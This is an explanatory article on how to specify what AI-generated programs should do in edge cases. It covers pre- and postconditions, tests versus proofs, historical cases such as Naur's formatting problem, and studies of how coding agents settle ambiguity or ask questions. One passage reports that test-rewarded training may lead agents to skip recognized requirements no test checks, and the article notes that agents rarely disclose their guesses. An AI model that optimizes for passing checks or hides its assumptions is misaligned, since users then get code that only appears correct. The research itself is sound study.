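# The specification problem in AI-generated software: deciding what a program should do in edge cases

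## What does a specification say, and what can a checker establish?

A specification defines which outputs are correct for a program's inputs. People write specifications in ordinary prose, as sets of tests, or in logic. A formal specification is written in a language with exact meaning, so a machine can check a program against it. Most software has no formal specification. Instead, a programmer starts with a short request and fills in the rest from experience or by asking the person who made it.

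Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision, now do much of that programmer's work. An agent can run its code against thousands of tests and can sometimes produce a mathematical proof that the code is correct. But tests and proofs only check a program against a stated requirement. A person or a program must still decide what the code should do in cases the request doesn't mention, such as what to return for an empty list, how to break a tie, or what to do when a number is too large for the space set aside for it. These are called edge cases, which are inputs or situations at the boundary of the usual ones. The specification problem is how to decide them as the user would want and write the decisions down in a form that a machine can check.

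### Intent and specification as two relations

A program is correct or incorrect only with respect to a particular specification. Ernst, in *Comparing procedure specifications*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, calls it meaningless to say that a program is correct without naming one. When a program doesn't satisfy its specification, the program, the specification, or both may be wrong.

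The intent is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do, whether or not they have said it or even thought of it. It can be modeled as a relation *I*, the set of all pairs (*x*, *y*) such that the user would accept output *y* for input *x*. One input may have several acceptable outputs. For example, a user who asks for a square root of 4 may accept either 2 or −2. The program need not handle inputs that appear in no pair. A program *p* does what the user wants if, for every input *x* that appears in *I*, the pair (*x*, *p*(*x*)) belongs to *I*.

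Nobody can write *I* out in full, because it is usually infinite and the user has never considered most of it. So anyone who wants to check a program works with a second relation *S*, the specification, and hopes that it matches *I*. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of whether language models can write such specifications, calls *S* faithful when the two relations are equal. The paper takes the text of a programming-contest problem to define the intent. This is reasonable because contest setters try to cover every case, but an everyday request covers far fewer cases.

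A specification is too weak if it accepts behaviour the user would call wrong, and too strong if it rejects behaviour the user would accept. The same specification can be too weak on some inputs and too strong on others.

Formal specifications usually come in two parts. The precondition says which inputs the program must handle. The postcondition says which outputs are correct for a given input. A program satisfies the specification if, for every input *x*,

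Pre(*x*) implies Post(*x*, *p*(*x*)).

The form goes back to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Queen's University summarizes Hoare's notation as meaning that if one assertion is true before the program starts, another is true when it has finished.

If the precondition is false, the implication holds whatever the program does. According to MIT's *6.005 — Software Construction*, the program may then return an arbitrary result, throw an exception or never stop. Allowing this can make sense when the precondition is slow to check. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. In an array of 200,000 elements it needs about 18 looks. Checking first that the array is sorted would mean reading all 200,000, which would take away the speed advantage. Ernst's rule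 of thumb is to check a precondition when the check is fast, and sortedness is his example of one to leave unchecked.

### One example, four ways to get it wrong

Agarwal and colleagues work through a small example. The program receives a sorted array of *n* integers, with *n* between 1 and 200,000, and an integer *k*. It must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from zero, or −1 if *k* does not occur.

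A faithful precondition requires that the array has *n* elements, with *n* in the stated range, and that no element is smaller than the one before it. A faithful postcondition requires that the result is either −1, if *k* is not in the array, or the first position that holds *k*. Each of the four faulty versions below differs from this specification by about one clause, and one case is enough to show the fault.

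| Fault | What the faulty version requires | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Every element is larger than the one before | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], searching for 20: a valid input, rejected |
| Precondition too weak | The array has *n* elements, in any order | [3, 2, 3], searching for 2: an unsorted input, accepted |
| Postcondition too strong | The result is a position that holds *k* | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], searching for 24, output −1: correct, rejected |
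| Postcondition too weak | The result is any position that holds *k*, or −1 if there is none | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], searching for 20, output 3: wrong (the answer is 1), accepted |

Suppose an agent tries to prove that its program meets each of these specifications. It uses a verifier, which is a program that checks a proof that code meets its formal specification on every allowed input.

No program can satisfy the postcondition that is too strong, because no output is acceptable when *k* is missing. Under the precondition that is too weak, ordinary binary search fails. When searching [3, 2, 3] for the leftmost 3, it reads the 2 in the middle, discards the left half and returns position 2 instead of 0. A slower left-to-right scan would pass. In both cases the checker rejects a good program, but somebody will probably notice and look for the reason.

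The checker reports neither of the other two faults. The postcondition that is too weak accepts a program that scans from the right and returns 3. The precondition that is too strong lets the program return anything when the array contains repeated values. "Leftmost" matters only for those arrays, so the specification no longer enforces that requirement, even though the postcondition still states it correctly.

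Strengthening a precondition therefore weakens the specification as a whole, unlike strengthening a postcondition. MIT's *Reading 5* (2023), a course text on designing specifications, gives the general rule that one specification is at least as strong as another exactly when its precondition is no stronger and its postcondition is no weaker on the inputs the other one covers. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that a specification admits an input-output pair whenever the precondition is false or the postcondition is true. If the precondition is never true, then every program satisfies the specification. To show that the usual scores can miss this fault, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a specification by hand that got a perfect score on tests of its postcondition but accepted none of the inputs it was supposed to cover. They did not measure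 how often models write such specifications.

The literature also describes these faults using the words "sound" and "complete", but papers define them differently. For Agarwal and colleagues, a sound specification accepts nothing wrong and a complete one accepts everything right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps the two meanings: a sound specification does not reject correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects incorrect behaviour. Huang and colleagues follow Lahiri's usage but measure against an existing program instead of the intent. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Agarwal and colleagues about postconditions but differs about preconditions, because it compares the sets of programs that satisfy two specifications, while Agarwal and colleagues compare the sets of valid inputs. Each usage is internally consistent. "Too weak" and "too strong" avoid this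 confusion, as long as it is clear whether they describe the precondition, the postcondition or the whole specification.

### Tests, runtime checks and proofs

A specification describes what the code should do, and checking whether the code does it is a separate job. Lahiri distinguishes three ways of checking, which differ mainly in how many inputs they cover.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. If fifty tests pass, the program is right on those fifty inputs. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of an exception: if the set of possible inputs is finite, one can try them all. This works for a function of a single byte, which has 256 inputs. It is infeasible for the search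 problem, because five 64-bit integers and a 64-bit value to look for already allow 2<sup>384</sup> combinations, including unsorted lists.

A runtime check is a condition that the program evaluates while in use. For instance, after a search returns position 3, the program can confirm that position 3 holds *k* and that position 2 does not. Such a check covers every input that arrives, including ones that no tester thought of. It adds some running time, and it can report an error only after an input has triggered it.

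A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, provided that its assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and other parts outside the program hold. It doesn't depend on someone happening to choose the right inputs to check, which is why proofs are so attractive to people who worry about AI-written code.

### From a single test to a whole language

Lahiri arranges specifications in four levels, from very partial to complete. The running example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

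Tests are the first level. A single test with the expected output [1, 3, 4] shows which of the two readings the user has in mind, but it specifies little else.

The next kind of specification is the code contract, a condition written in the programming language itself and evaluated as the program runs. Lahiri gives two for the second reading: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These conditions apply to any list, so they cover much more than the test does. But they don't specify the order of the result or rule out repeats, so for the input above, [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] both meet them. A user who expected the original order, or no repeats, would have to add a condition for each.

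The third level is logical contracts, written in languages designed for verification, such as Dafny, F* and Verus. These contracts can make claims about every element of an infinite set, which no program can test by checking each element, so they need a verifier. The last level is domain-specific languages, which are small notations for one kind of task. A specification in such a language is detailed enough for a tool to generate the code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which translates prose standards for network messages into such a language and has produced verified parsers for 20 formats. This approach removes the need to check separately written code against the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification describes the right message format.

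Lahiri regards the levels as complementary. The first two work in any mainstream language. How far to go depends on how much effort the program justifies. A few tests where a request is most likely to be misread may be enough for a small script, but not for a payment system.

### Behaviour left open on purpose and by oversight

A faithful specification need not determine every output. The MIT text compares two versions of the search problem, one that requires the lowest position holding the value and one that allows any position holding it. The second lets the programmer choose which position to return, so the caller must not rely on getting a particular one.

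Java's designers made this choice for the standard library's binary search. If several elements equal the search value, the Java documentation's *Module java.base* gives "no guarantee which one will be found", and if the array is unsorted, the results are undefined. The same page specifies that sorting an array of objects never reorders equal elements. The designers evidently considered ties in both cases but specified the outcome only for sorting.

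A bug report from December 1999, OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear* (1999), describes a case the documentation had not settled, an array that mixes strings with integers. The documentation specified an exception for elements that cannot be compared with each other, but left the results undefined for unsorted arrays. Both rules applied, because such an array cannot be sorted. Whether the code threw the exception depended on which values were in which positions, and a conformance test failed because of it.

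When behaviour is left open on purpose, the intent allows several outputs for the input, and the specification rightly accepts them all. When the gap is an oversight, the specification accepts outputs that the user would reject or has no view on yet. The text may look the same in both cases unless it marks the gap as deliberate, as Java's specification does for ties. Short requests are underspecified, meaning that several programs with different behaviour all satisfy them. They almost never mark which gaps are deliberate, so an agent has to guess.

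### What a passed check leaves unanswered

A verifier receives a program and a specification, but not the user's intent, which exists only in the user's head. Lahiri concludes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. *SpecAgent* (2026) similarly states that successful verification establishes that the program and specification are consistent, but not that the specification is strong enough.

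Writing a specification twice can fail to expose a mistake that both versions share. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 300 programming problems two formal postconditions, one for proofs and one that a computer can run on test cases. It also includes a proof for each problem that the two agree on all valid inputs. Expert reviewers then found 9 problems in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the task.

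Even a simple program can have a faulty specification. Nair and colleagues examined a reference specification, from an existing benchmark, for the area of a triangle with a given base and height. Because of a misplaced condition, the formula constrained the result only when the base was zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the area is 3, but a program that returned 999 would satisfy the specification. A verifier would be correct to pass this program, since the code matches the formula, but the proof would not establish that the formula matches what anyone meant by area.

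## Why is it hard to decide what a program should do in every case?

With a perfect checker, somebody would still have to choose the specification. Gerhart (1978) treated this as a separate job from proof in *Program Verification in the 1980s*. The choice is hard even for very small programs, because a short request leaves many things undecided.

### How many programs fit one request

Lahiri gives two readings of the request "remove duplicates from a list", keeping one copy of each value or dropping every repeated value, but the request is ambiguous in other ways too. The table lists six questions about it, each with two reasonable answers. The last column shows how one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, behaves. Lahiri presents this line as a language model's typical answer when the list holds integers. It stores the values as the keys of a dictionary, which cannot hold the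 same key twice, and then turns the keys back into a list.

| Question | One answer | Another answer | The Python line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a repeated value? | Keep one copy | Drop it entirely | Keeps one copy |
| What order is the result in? | As in the input | Ascending | As in the input |
| Are 1 and 1.0 duplicates? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are "Apple" and "apple" duplicates? | Yes | No | No |
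| What happens to the original list? | It stays as it was | It loses its duplicates | It stays as it was |
| What if there is no list at all, only a missing value? | Return an empty list | Report an error | Reports an error |

Any answer to one question can go with any answer to the others, so the six questions allow 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 different behaviours that all fit the request. In general, *k* independent two-way choices give 2<sup>*k*</sup> behaviours, so ten choices give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

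Suppose the user adds an ordinary test requiring that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] give [1, 2, 3, 4]. This settles the first question, since dropping the 2 entirely would give [1, 3, 4], but it leaves the others open. The expected output is in both ascending and original order, and the list contains neither 1.0 nor any text. The test also checks only the returned list, so it would miss a change to the original. Of the 64 behaviours, 32 pass.

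A test that settles *j* of the *k* choices leaves 2<sup>*k*−*j*</sup> behaviours, so a test that settles several choices at once rules out most of the possible behaviours. For example, a test could give the program [2, 1, 1.0, 2] and check that it returns [2, 1] and leaves the original list unchanged. Only 4 of the 64 behaviours pass. But nobody would write this test without first thinking of the four questions it settles, and that takes most of the effort.

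The count of six is also too low. The Python line stops with an error if the list contains other lists, because Python doesn't allow a list as a dictionary key. The line also treats the logical value True as a duplicate of 1, because the two are equal in Python. Java's standard collections would keep both an integer 1 and a floating-point 1.0, so a programmer who moved the code from Python to Java could change the answer to the third question without realizing the question existed.

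Larger programs add choices about how features combine. A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 features make 435 pairs. Two features can each be completely specified while their combination isn't specified at all. For example, suppose an online shop takes $20 off any order of $100 or more and gives refunds. A customer buys two items at $60 each, pays $100, and sends one back. The shop could refund $60, the price of the item; $50, half of what the customer paid; or $40, because the remaining $60 order doesn't qualify for the discount and the customer should pay full price for it.

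Thirty tests that each exercise one feature cover none of these pairs, and a test that uses five features together covers at most ten. Most pairs probably don't interact in a way that matters, so the shop's owner faces far fewer than 435 decisions. But someone has to check each pair to know that it is harmless, and this becomes impossible as features are added. The Linux kernel has around 15,000 configuration options, according to Shape of Code's *Programming language choice is becoming a build option* (2026), a software engineering blog post. Those options form about 112 million pairs.

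### Where open cases come from

The counts don't show whether anyone already knows the right answer. That depends on why the case is open.

Sometimes everyone involved thinks the answer is too obvious to write down. Suppose a website owner asks for a feature that emails users a link to reset a forgotten password. An agent builds it, and a test confirms that the link opens the right page and that the new password works. But the link keeps working after the user has reset the password, so anyone who finds the email a year later, on a shared computer or in a stolen mailbox, can take over the account. The owner never said that the link should work only once. Most people wouldn't think to say so, though a programmer who had built password resets before would probably build it that way without asking.

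Experts leave conventions out of specifications too. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a paper written with Lawrence Yelowitz about mistakes in published examples of careful programming. Several authors had specified sorting by requiring only that the result be in order, so a program that overwrites every element with zero would meet the specification. Others had specified searching without forbidding changes to the table, so a program could write the missing value into the first position and then report finding it there. Gerhart and Yelowitz call leaving the table unchanged "just a convention by which programmers abide".

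One of the mistakes was Gerhart's own. A magic square is a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Gerhart had proved a program correct against that description, but had forgotten to require that an *n*-by-*n* grid contain each number from 1 to *n*<sup>2</sup>, so a grid of zeros qualified. In a story from the paper, a professor set the same incomplete problem as an assignment, and a student handed in the grid of zeros. The professor was furious but had to admit that it met the stated requirements.

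Ambiguous wording causes a different problem, because the user often has a clear answer in mind and believes they have given it. Meyer (1985) defines an ambiguity as wording that allows at least two interpretations of some feature of the problem. For example, "Notify customers and staff who have opted in" is ambiguous because "who have opted in" may apply to both groups or only to staff.

Even a single technical word can make it hard to decide what a program should do. "Leftpad" is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, and people have submitted formally verified versions of it to a public collection. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses a claim that most of these versions have bugs. A Hebrew letter with several marks looks like one character on the screen, but a computer stores it as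 several, so a version proved correct in the language Lean adds too few dashes when padding it. "Length" could mean the number of stored characters or the number a reader sees, and nobody had to choose between them as long as the texts were in plain English.

Requirements can also be clear and still conflict. Suppose a company must delete a customer's data on request and must also keep every invoice for seven years. When a customer who has bought something asks for deletion, no program can satisfy both rules. Better wording won't help, because somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. The Java search documentation contained such a conflict for arrays that mix strings with integers, and it was discovered only when a test failed.

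Finally, there may be no intent to discover for cases that nobody has considered. The standard for the C programming language leaves some behaviour undefined by not mentioning it. Shape of Code distinguishes between omissions that the standards committee discussed and chose to keep, and omissions that it never noticed. When someone finds an unnoticed omission, it often becomes a defect report, and sometimes the committee then decides to leave the behaviour undefined. The committee now has an intent that it didn't have before, though the text of the standard may not change.

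It is hard to treat a user's intent as a fixed set of acceptable input-output pairs when the user hasn't considered every case. For example, a user who has never thought about what should happen when two people rename the same file at the same moment may give different answers depending on when they are asked and which options they are shown. Until someone asks, whoever writes the code decides, and it is hard to call that decision a mistake even if the user later dislikes it.

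### Naur's text-formatting problem

The best-known demonstration of these difficulties uses a problem that takes three lines to state. In *Programming by action clusters* (1969), Peter Naur proposed a systematic way to build programs by turning the requirements into small groups of statements and assembling the program from them. His example was a program that rearranges a text into lines. The text consists of words separated by blanks or newline characters. The program may break lines only where the text already has a blank or a newline, must fill each line as far as possible, and may put no more than a fixed number of characters, MAXPOS, on any line. If MAXPOS is 8, "one two six" becomes two lines, "one two" and "six".

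Naur published a program for this problem with a proof that it met the requirements. Six years later, when many researchers regarded testing as a poor substitute for proof, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) defended testing in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* by pointing to errors in programs that had been proved correct, including Naur's. They counted seven in his, ranging from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of Meyer's 1985 paper of the same name. Some were ordinary mistakes that the proof had missed. For example, the program usually put a blank before the first word, and it lost the last word of the text unless a blank or newline followed it.

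But Goodenough and Gerhart traced part of the trouble to the three rules themselves. Suppose the limit is 8 and the text contains the word "extraordinary", which has 13 letters. The program must not break the word, because it contains no blank, and must not leave it whole, because the line would be too long. No output obeys all the rules, and Naur didn't say what the program should do in that case. He also didn't say whether two blanks between words should stay two blanks or become one.

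Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a new description of the problem with great care, and it was four times as long as Naur's. Meyer then went through it almost phrase by phrase and found six of what he called the seven sins of the specifier. One was an ambiguity in the treatment of errors. If an error occurred, the output was supposed to match the input up to that point, but the point could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word. Meyer also found "silence", a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers, because readers had to work out what a line was from a passing remark near the end. The description also included a special end-of-text character that only some computers of the time needed, which was part of one possible solution rather than part of the problem.

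Meyer counted it as a contradiction that the input was a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A reader of the blog summary objected that Goodenough and Gerhart had said only that the input *can be viewed* as a sequence of words. That objection seems fair. The ambiguity about errors is a more serious problem, because two programmers could follow the same text carefully and write programs that behave differently.

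Meyer's remedy was to state the problem in mathematics and then translate the result back into better English. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) calls this a "formal picnic". Anyone who tries to prove that the formatting problem always has a solution soon runs into the case of a word too long to fit on a line, and has to consider what the program should do with it.

Meyer's specification, translated back into English, is twice as long as Naur's and half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. It requires the output to match the input, except that each run of blanks and newlines becomes a single blank or newline. Any MAXPOS + 1 characters in a row must include a newline, and the number of newlines must be as small as possible. If a word has more than MAXPOS characters, the program must output everything up to that word's MAXPOS-th character and then report an error. If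 MAXPOS is 8, for example, the program turns "an extraordinary day" into "an" on one line and "extraord" on the next, then reports an error.

This version settles far more cases than Naur's rules did, but Meyer still had to choose how to settle them. The mathematics showed that over-long words needed a rule, and he picked one. Another writer might have had the program stop before the long word, or put it on a line of its own that exceeds the limit. Naur's three rules don't favour any of these options. Meyer's version also differs from Naur's for ordinary text. With a limit of 8, "one two six" can now be split into "one" and "two six", because this uses one newline, the same number as "one two" and "six". Naur's second rule excludes that output, since "two" would have fitted on the first line. Whether Meyer's version is too weak depends on whether the user cares about full lines or only about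 the number of lines.

Naur's problem is a single example that Meyer chose to make the case for formal methods, so it doesn't show how often everyday requests go wrong. But carelessness is hard to blame here, because these were specialists writing about correctness, and each of them had the previous attempt to learn from. The example is also evidence against the natural response of adding more explanation. Meyer thinks each clarification in Goodenough and Gerhart's text created new chances for confusion, and that the same process in industry leads to documents of thousands of pages that nobody consults.

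### Can the decisions come before the code?

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in 1986 that this difficulty will never go away. He distinguished the concept behind a piece of software, meaning its data, its algorithms and how they fit together, from the work of expressing that concept in a programming language. He thought the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concept, and that mistakes in expressing it were minor by comparison. If he was right, better tools for writing code can't remove most of the difficulty.

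Coding agents severely test this argument because they greatly reduce the work of expressing a program in code. Shape of Code describes using an agent to convert one directory of the Linux kernel into both Cobol and Fortran, and predicts that the choice of programming language will become little more than a setting. Both versions compile, though neither connects to the rest of the kernel. Brooks would presumably not have changed his mind, since a translation leaves the program's concept unchanged.

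The best reply to Brooks is that specifying, designing and testing are separate jobs, and that machines can do much of each. Agents already do much of the design and testing. Much of a specification can also be copied from earlier programs, because most new ones resemble them. Someone who asks for an online shop doesn't need to invent the shopping basket, and an agent that has seen thousands of password resets may make the link work only once without being told. This reply works well for conventions but poorly for the $60 item, where the owner has to decide how generous the shop should be, and for conflicting rules, where other companies' choices don't settle what this one should give up.

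In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued against trying to finish a specification before anyone writes code. Their first reason is that the available technology may force a change in the specification. Suppose a program needs a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first removed. If a programmer builds it from an array of fixed size, the stack has a maximum depth that was not in the specification, and somebody must decide what happens when it is full. Their second reason is that an implementation can suggest improvements. A programmer who builds an editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine may find that the routine supports wildcards, and decide that users should have them too.

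The Python line for removing duplicates fits the first argument well, since the question about lists inside lists arises only because the line uses a dictionary. Swartout and Balzer's point also helps explain why people take so long to consider some cases, which don't exist until someone picks a design.

Berry and Wing (1984) looked at two methods that had produced good software: writing a specification before the program and building a prototype before the program. They suggested that both may work mainly because the final program is the second time that someone has thought the problem through. If they are right, early coding is not uniquely able to reveal open cases, and a careful specification could reveal many of them too, though not all, as the stack shows.

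A more direct reply is that the specification can be revised during implementation. Once the programmer has chosen the array, someone can write down the maximum depth and what should happen beyond it, and a checker can enforce the new text as strictly as the old. Swartout and Balzer give good reasons not to expect a complete specification at the start, but their reasons don't justify finishing without one.

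In June 2026, Shape of Code proposed that a developer start with an outline, have a language model write some code, and use the transcript of the conversation to update the specification. The model then rewrites all the software from the updated specification, the developer tests the result, and the cycle repeats. The transcript contains the model's guesses as well as the developer's decisions. If the specification doesn't distinguish between them, nobody can tell later which behaviour a person wanted.

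### How small choices become requirements

Some of these choices matter only when other people build on the code. Someone who removes duplicates from a list of email addresses once, for example, probably doesn't care what order the addresses come out in. But according to Hyrum's law, once a piece of software has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, whatever the documentation promises. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer who noticed this while changing widely used code at Google.

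Suppose a sales report uses a function to remove duplicates from a customer's purchases, then labels the first item in the result "first purchase". This works as long as the function keeps the original order. If a later version returns the items alphabetically, the report is wrong for most customers, even though both versions remove duplicates as requested. The programmer who wrote the report relied on the order of the items, which whoever wrote the function may never have considered.

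Python's dictionaries have a similar history. The line in the table preserves the original order only because dictionaries keep their keys in the order a program adds them. They began to do so in 2016, in version 3.6 of the standard Python implementation, as a side effect of a more compact storage format, and the developers warned users not to rely on it. The language has guaranteed this order since version 3.7. In older versions, the same line could return the values in a different order.

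The designers of the language Go instead declared the order of entries in its equivalent of a dictionary unpredictable. They had the system vary the order deliberately, so that a program that depends on it is likely to fail while its author is still working on it. This works well for ordering, but designers can't randomize everything users may come to depend on, which can include how fast a function runs or the exact wording of an error message.

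Coding agents make this problem more pressing because they make it easy to rewrite a program from scratch. A human programmer who fixes one bug usually leaves the rest of the code alone, so its accidental behaviour stays the same. If a model rewrites the whole program from its specification after every change, as in the cycle that Shape of Code describes, anything the specification leaves open may change each time.

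## How do code-writing models settle what a request leaves open?

A program does something on every input it receives, even if it only crashes. So whoever writes a program from a short request also decides what it does in every case the request left open, whether or not they notice those cases. Language models make these decisions too, and they rarely mention them.

A model writes code in small pieces, each time picking a likely continuation of the request and the code so far. In the Python line for removing duplicates, using a dictionary settles several questions at once, without the model having to consider any of them separately. If most programs that remove duplicates in its training data keep one copy, it will probably write one that does too. Lahiri calls this statistical pattern-matching with no grounding in what the particular user wants, and contrasts it with human developers, who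 resolve ambiguities through conversation and knowledge of the field.

The online shop, for example, must decide how much to refund when a customer returns one of two discounted items. A developer who works for the shop may have read its returns policy, and can ask the owner. A model can give a good account of what shops usually do, but it can get this shop's policy only from the request, the project's files or the answer to a question.

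Human programmers also guess. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on underspecified requests, points out that programmers who use somebody else's library rarely read its code and instead rely on a short description and many unwritten assumptions. Leaving things out is often sensible, and *TestJack* (2026), an audit of the tests researchers use to grade coding agents, notes that an omission does no harm when writer and reader share the same background. It also suggests two reasons an agent might skip a requirement it has recognized: training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test checks, and the software that runs an agent often instructs it to make minimal changes.

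### Which answers agents choose

Coding agents settle some open choices consistently. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models, to add a function to a small web service for managing tasks. Each of six versions of the assignment left one design choice open, such as whether to return a task's ID as the number 1 or the text "1", or whether to name a field "completed" or "is_completed". The tests accepted either answer. When the project contained no similar code to copy, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs.

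In each case, the agents most often chose the most direct option. They usually returned the ID as the database stores it, used the shorter name, and added no wrapper around the data. Zhu and colleagues did not examine training data, so their experiment can't show whether agents prefer these answers because they are common in that data or because they are simple. The choice can matter to the user, since a program that expects the text "1" may not recognize the number 1.

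Existing code easily overrides these defaults. When all the similar functions in the project used the opposite design, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 runs. This is less surprising because the instructions told them to follow the project's conventions, but they still had to work out what those were. They relied almost entirely on the closest code. When three files that handled tasks used the less usual design, agents adopted it in 347 of 360 runs. When the three files handled projects instead, agents adopted it in only 13 of 360, because the task files still used the other design. So an agent is unlikely to copy a company's preferred design if it appears only in another part of the software.

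A written rule works much better than a code example alone. When all the existing code used a different design, agents given a sentence stating the desired design and its priority chose that design in 59 of 60 runs. With a code example but no such sentence, they chose it in 38, and with no guidance they never did. People can therefore override an agent's default with one sentence, provided they know there is something to decide.

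Agents also make larger choices, such as which libraries to use. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) looked at changes that agents proposed to real projects and found that their library choices follow the norms of each programming language. They used React and Next for websites in TypeScript, and numpy and pandas for data in Python. This is weaker evidence about the agents' own preferences, because many of the projects presumably used these libraries already.

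One choice can also determine others. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes nine runs in which GPT agents built a software library from an empty folder. Strict type checking, which catches more mistakes but forces programmers to be more explicit, was on in all nine because the project generator the agents picked turns it on by default. The people who wrote the generator chose that setting, and the user and the model may never have thought about it.

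### How often models ask

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) was an early test of whether models write code or ask questions when a request is unclear. It used 762 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete versions of 164 short Python problems. More than 60% of the responses contained code instead of questions. For most models, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 35% to 52%.

Some of the models that didn't ask clarifying questions were right not to. One of the original problems was to increase every number in a list by 1. The ambiguous version replaced "by 1" with "by a number" but kept an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], so a careful reader could infer the missing 1. Wu and Fard acknowledge that such examples made it hard to write truly ambiguous problems.

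*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic test. A language model shortened 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects, removing details such as error messages and code. An agent received either the full issue or the short one, with instructions that either mildly invited questions ("neutral") or called them critical to success ("strong"). The table shows how often each model asked at least one question early in its work. An ideal model would ask about every short issue and no full ones.

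| Model | Short issues, neutral | Full issues, neutral | Short issues, strong | Full issues, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models almost never asked clarifying questions unless invited to. Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished full issues from short ones well, and only under some instructions. Llama asked about both kinds equally often, so its questions are no evidence that it detected missing information. Qwen never asked, although it was one of the best models in the group at programming.

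In a separate experiment, the instructions required agents to ask questions, and another language model played the user, answering from the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did when it had the full text from the start. The figure was up to 80% for the older Claude models, 59% for Deepseek and 54% for Llama. Asking raised the number of solved issues by up to 74% over working from the short issue alone. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. With about four questions per issue, Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information as Qwen did with six.

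These gains probably overstate how much asking questions helps with real users, because the simulated user had a finished description to consult, whereas a real user may never have thought about the case. The experiment may also overstate how well models guess. The projects are public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that some models may have solved short issues because they had seen the solutions in training.

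*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how often models ask for clarification when they have a tool for it but don't have to use it. Each model worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 had already taken 43% of its actions before its first question, and Claude 50%, so they may have based much of their work on guesses by then.

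Asking questions also helps on whole projects. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 games, small apps and websites, with simulated users whose way of talking came from real conversations between developers and agents. Models that asked questions before coding wrote better requirements documents and then better code. But the models that questioned users most effectively did not always write the best documents. Long conversations with vague users produced little. New requirements often emerged only in later rounds, when users changed their minds, so one round of questions at the start would have missed them.

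Published rates are a poor guide to how often today's agents ask clarifying questions, because the rates vary widely with the model and the instructions, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

### What disagreement between programs can show

A model's programs may show where it guessed, even if it doesn't flag the guesses. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, request the same program several times, run all the versions on the same inputs, and count how often the outputs differ, which requires no answer key.

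Let *E* be the probability that a randomly chosen version gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let *I*, the incoherence, be the probability that two independently chosen versions give different outputs on the same input. If two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one of two versions is wrong is no more than *E* + *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*, or equivalently *E* ≥ *I*/2.

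Suppose a model writes ten programs to remove duplicates from a list. Given [3, 1, 3], seven return [3, 1] and three return [1, 3]. If these shares are the model's true probabilities, two independently written programs give different outputs with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. When the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so the error rate on this input is at least half of 0.42, or 0.21. The actual error rate is 0.3 if the user wants the original order and 0.7 if the user wants ascending order. It is 1 if the user wants to drop repeated values entirely, since none of the programs return the right answer, [1].

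Now suppose that all ten return [3, 1]. The incoherence is 0, so the formula only gives a lower bound of 0 on the error. The actual error is 0 if the user wants one copy of each value in the original order and 1 if the user wants either of the other results, and the agreement among the ten doesn't show which the user wants.

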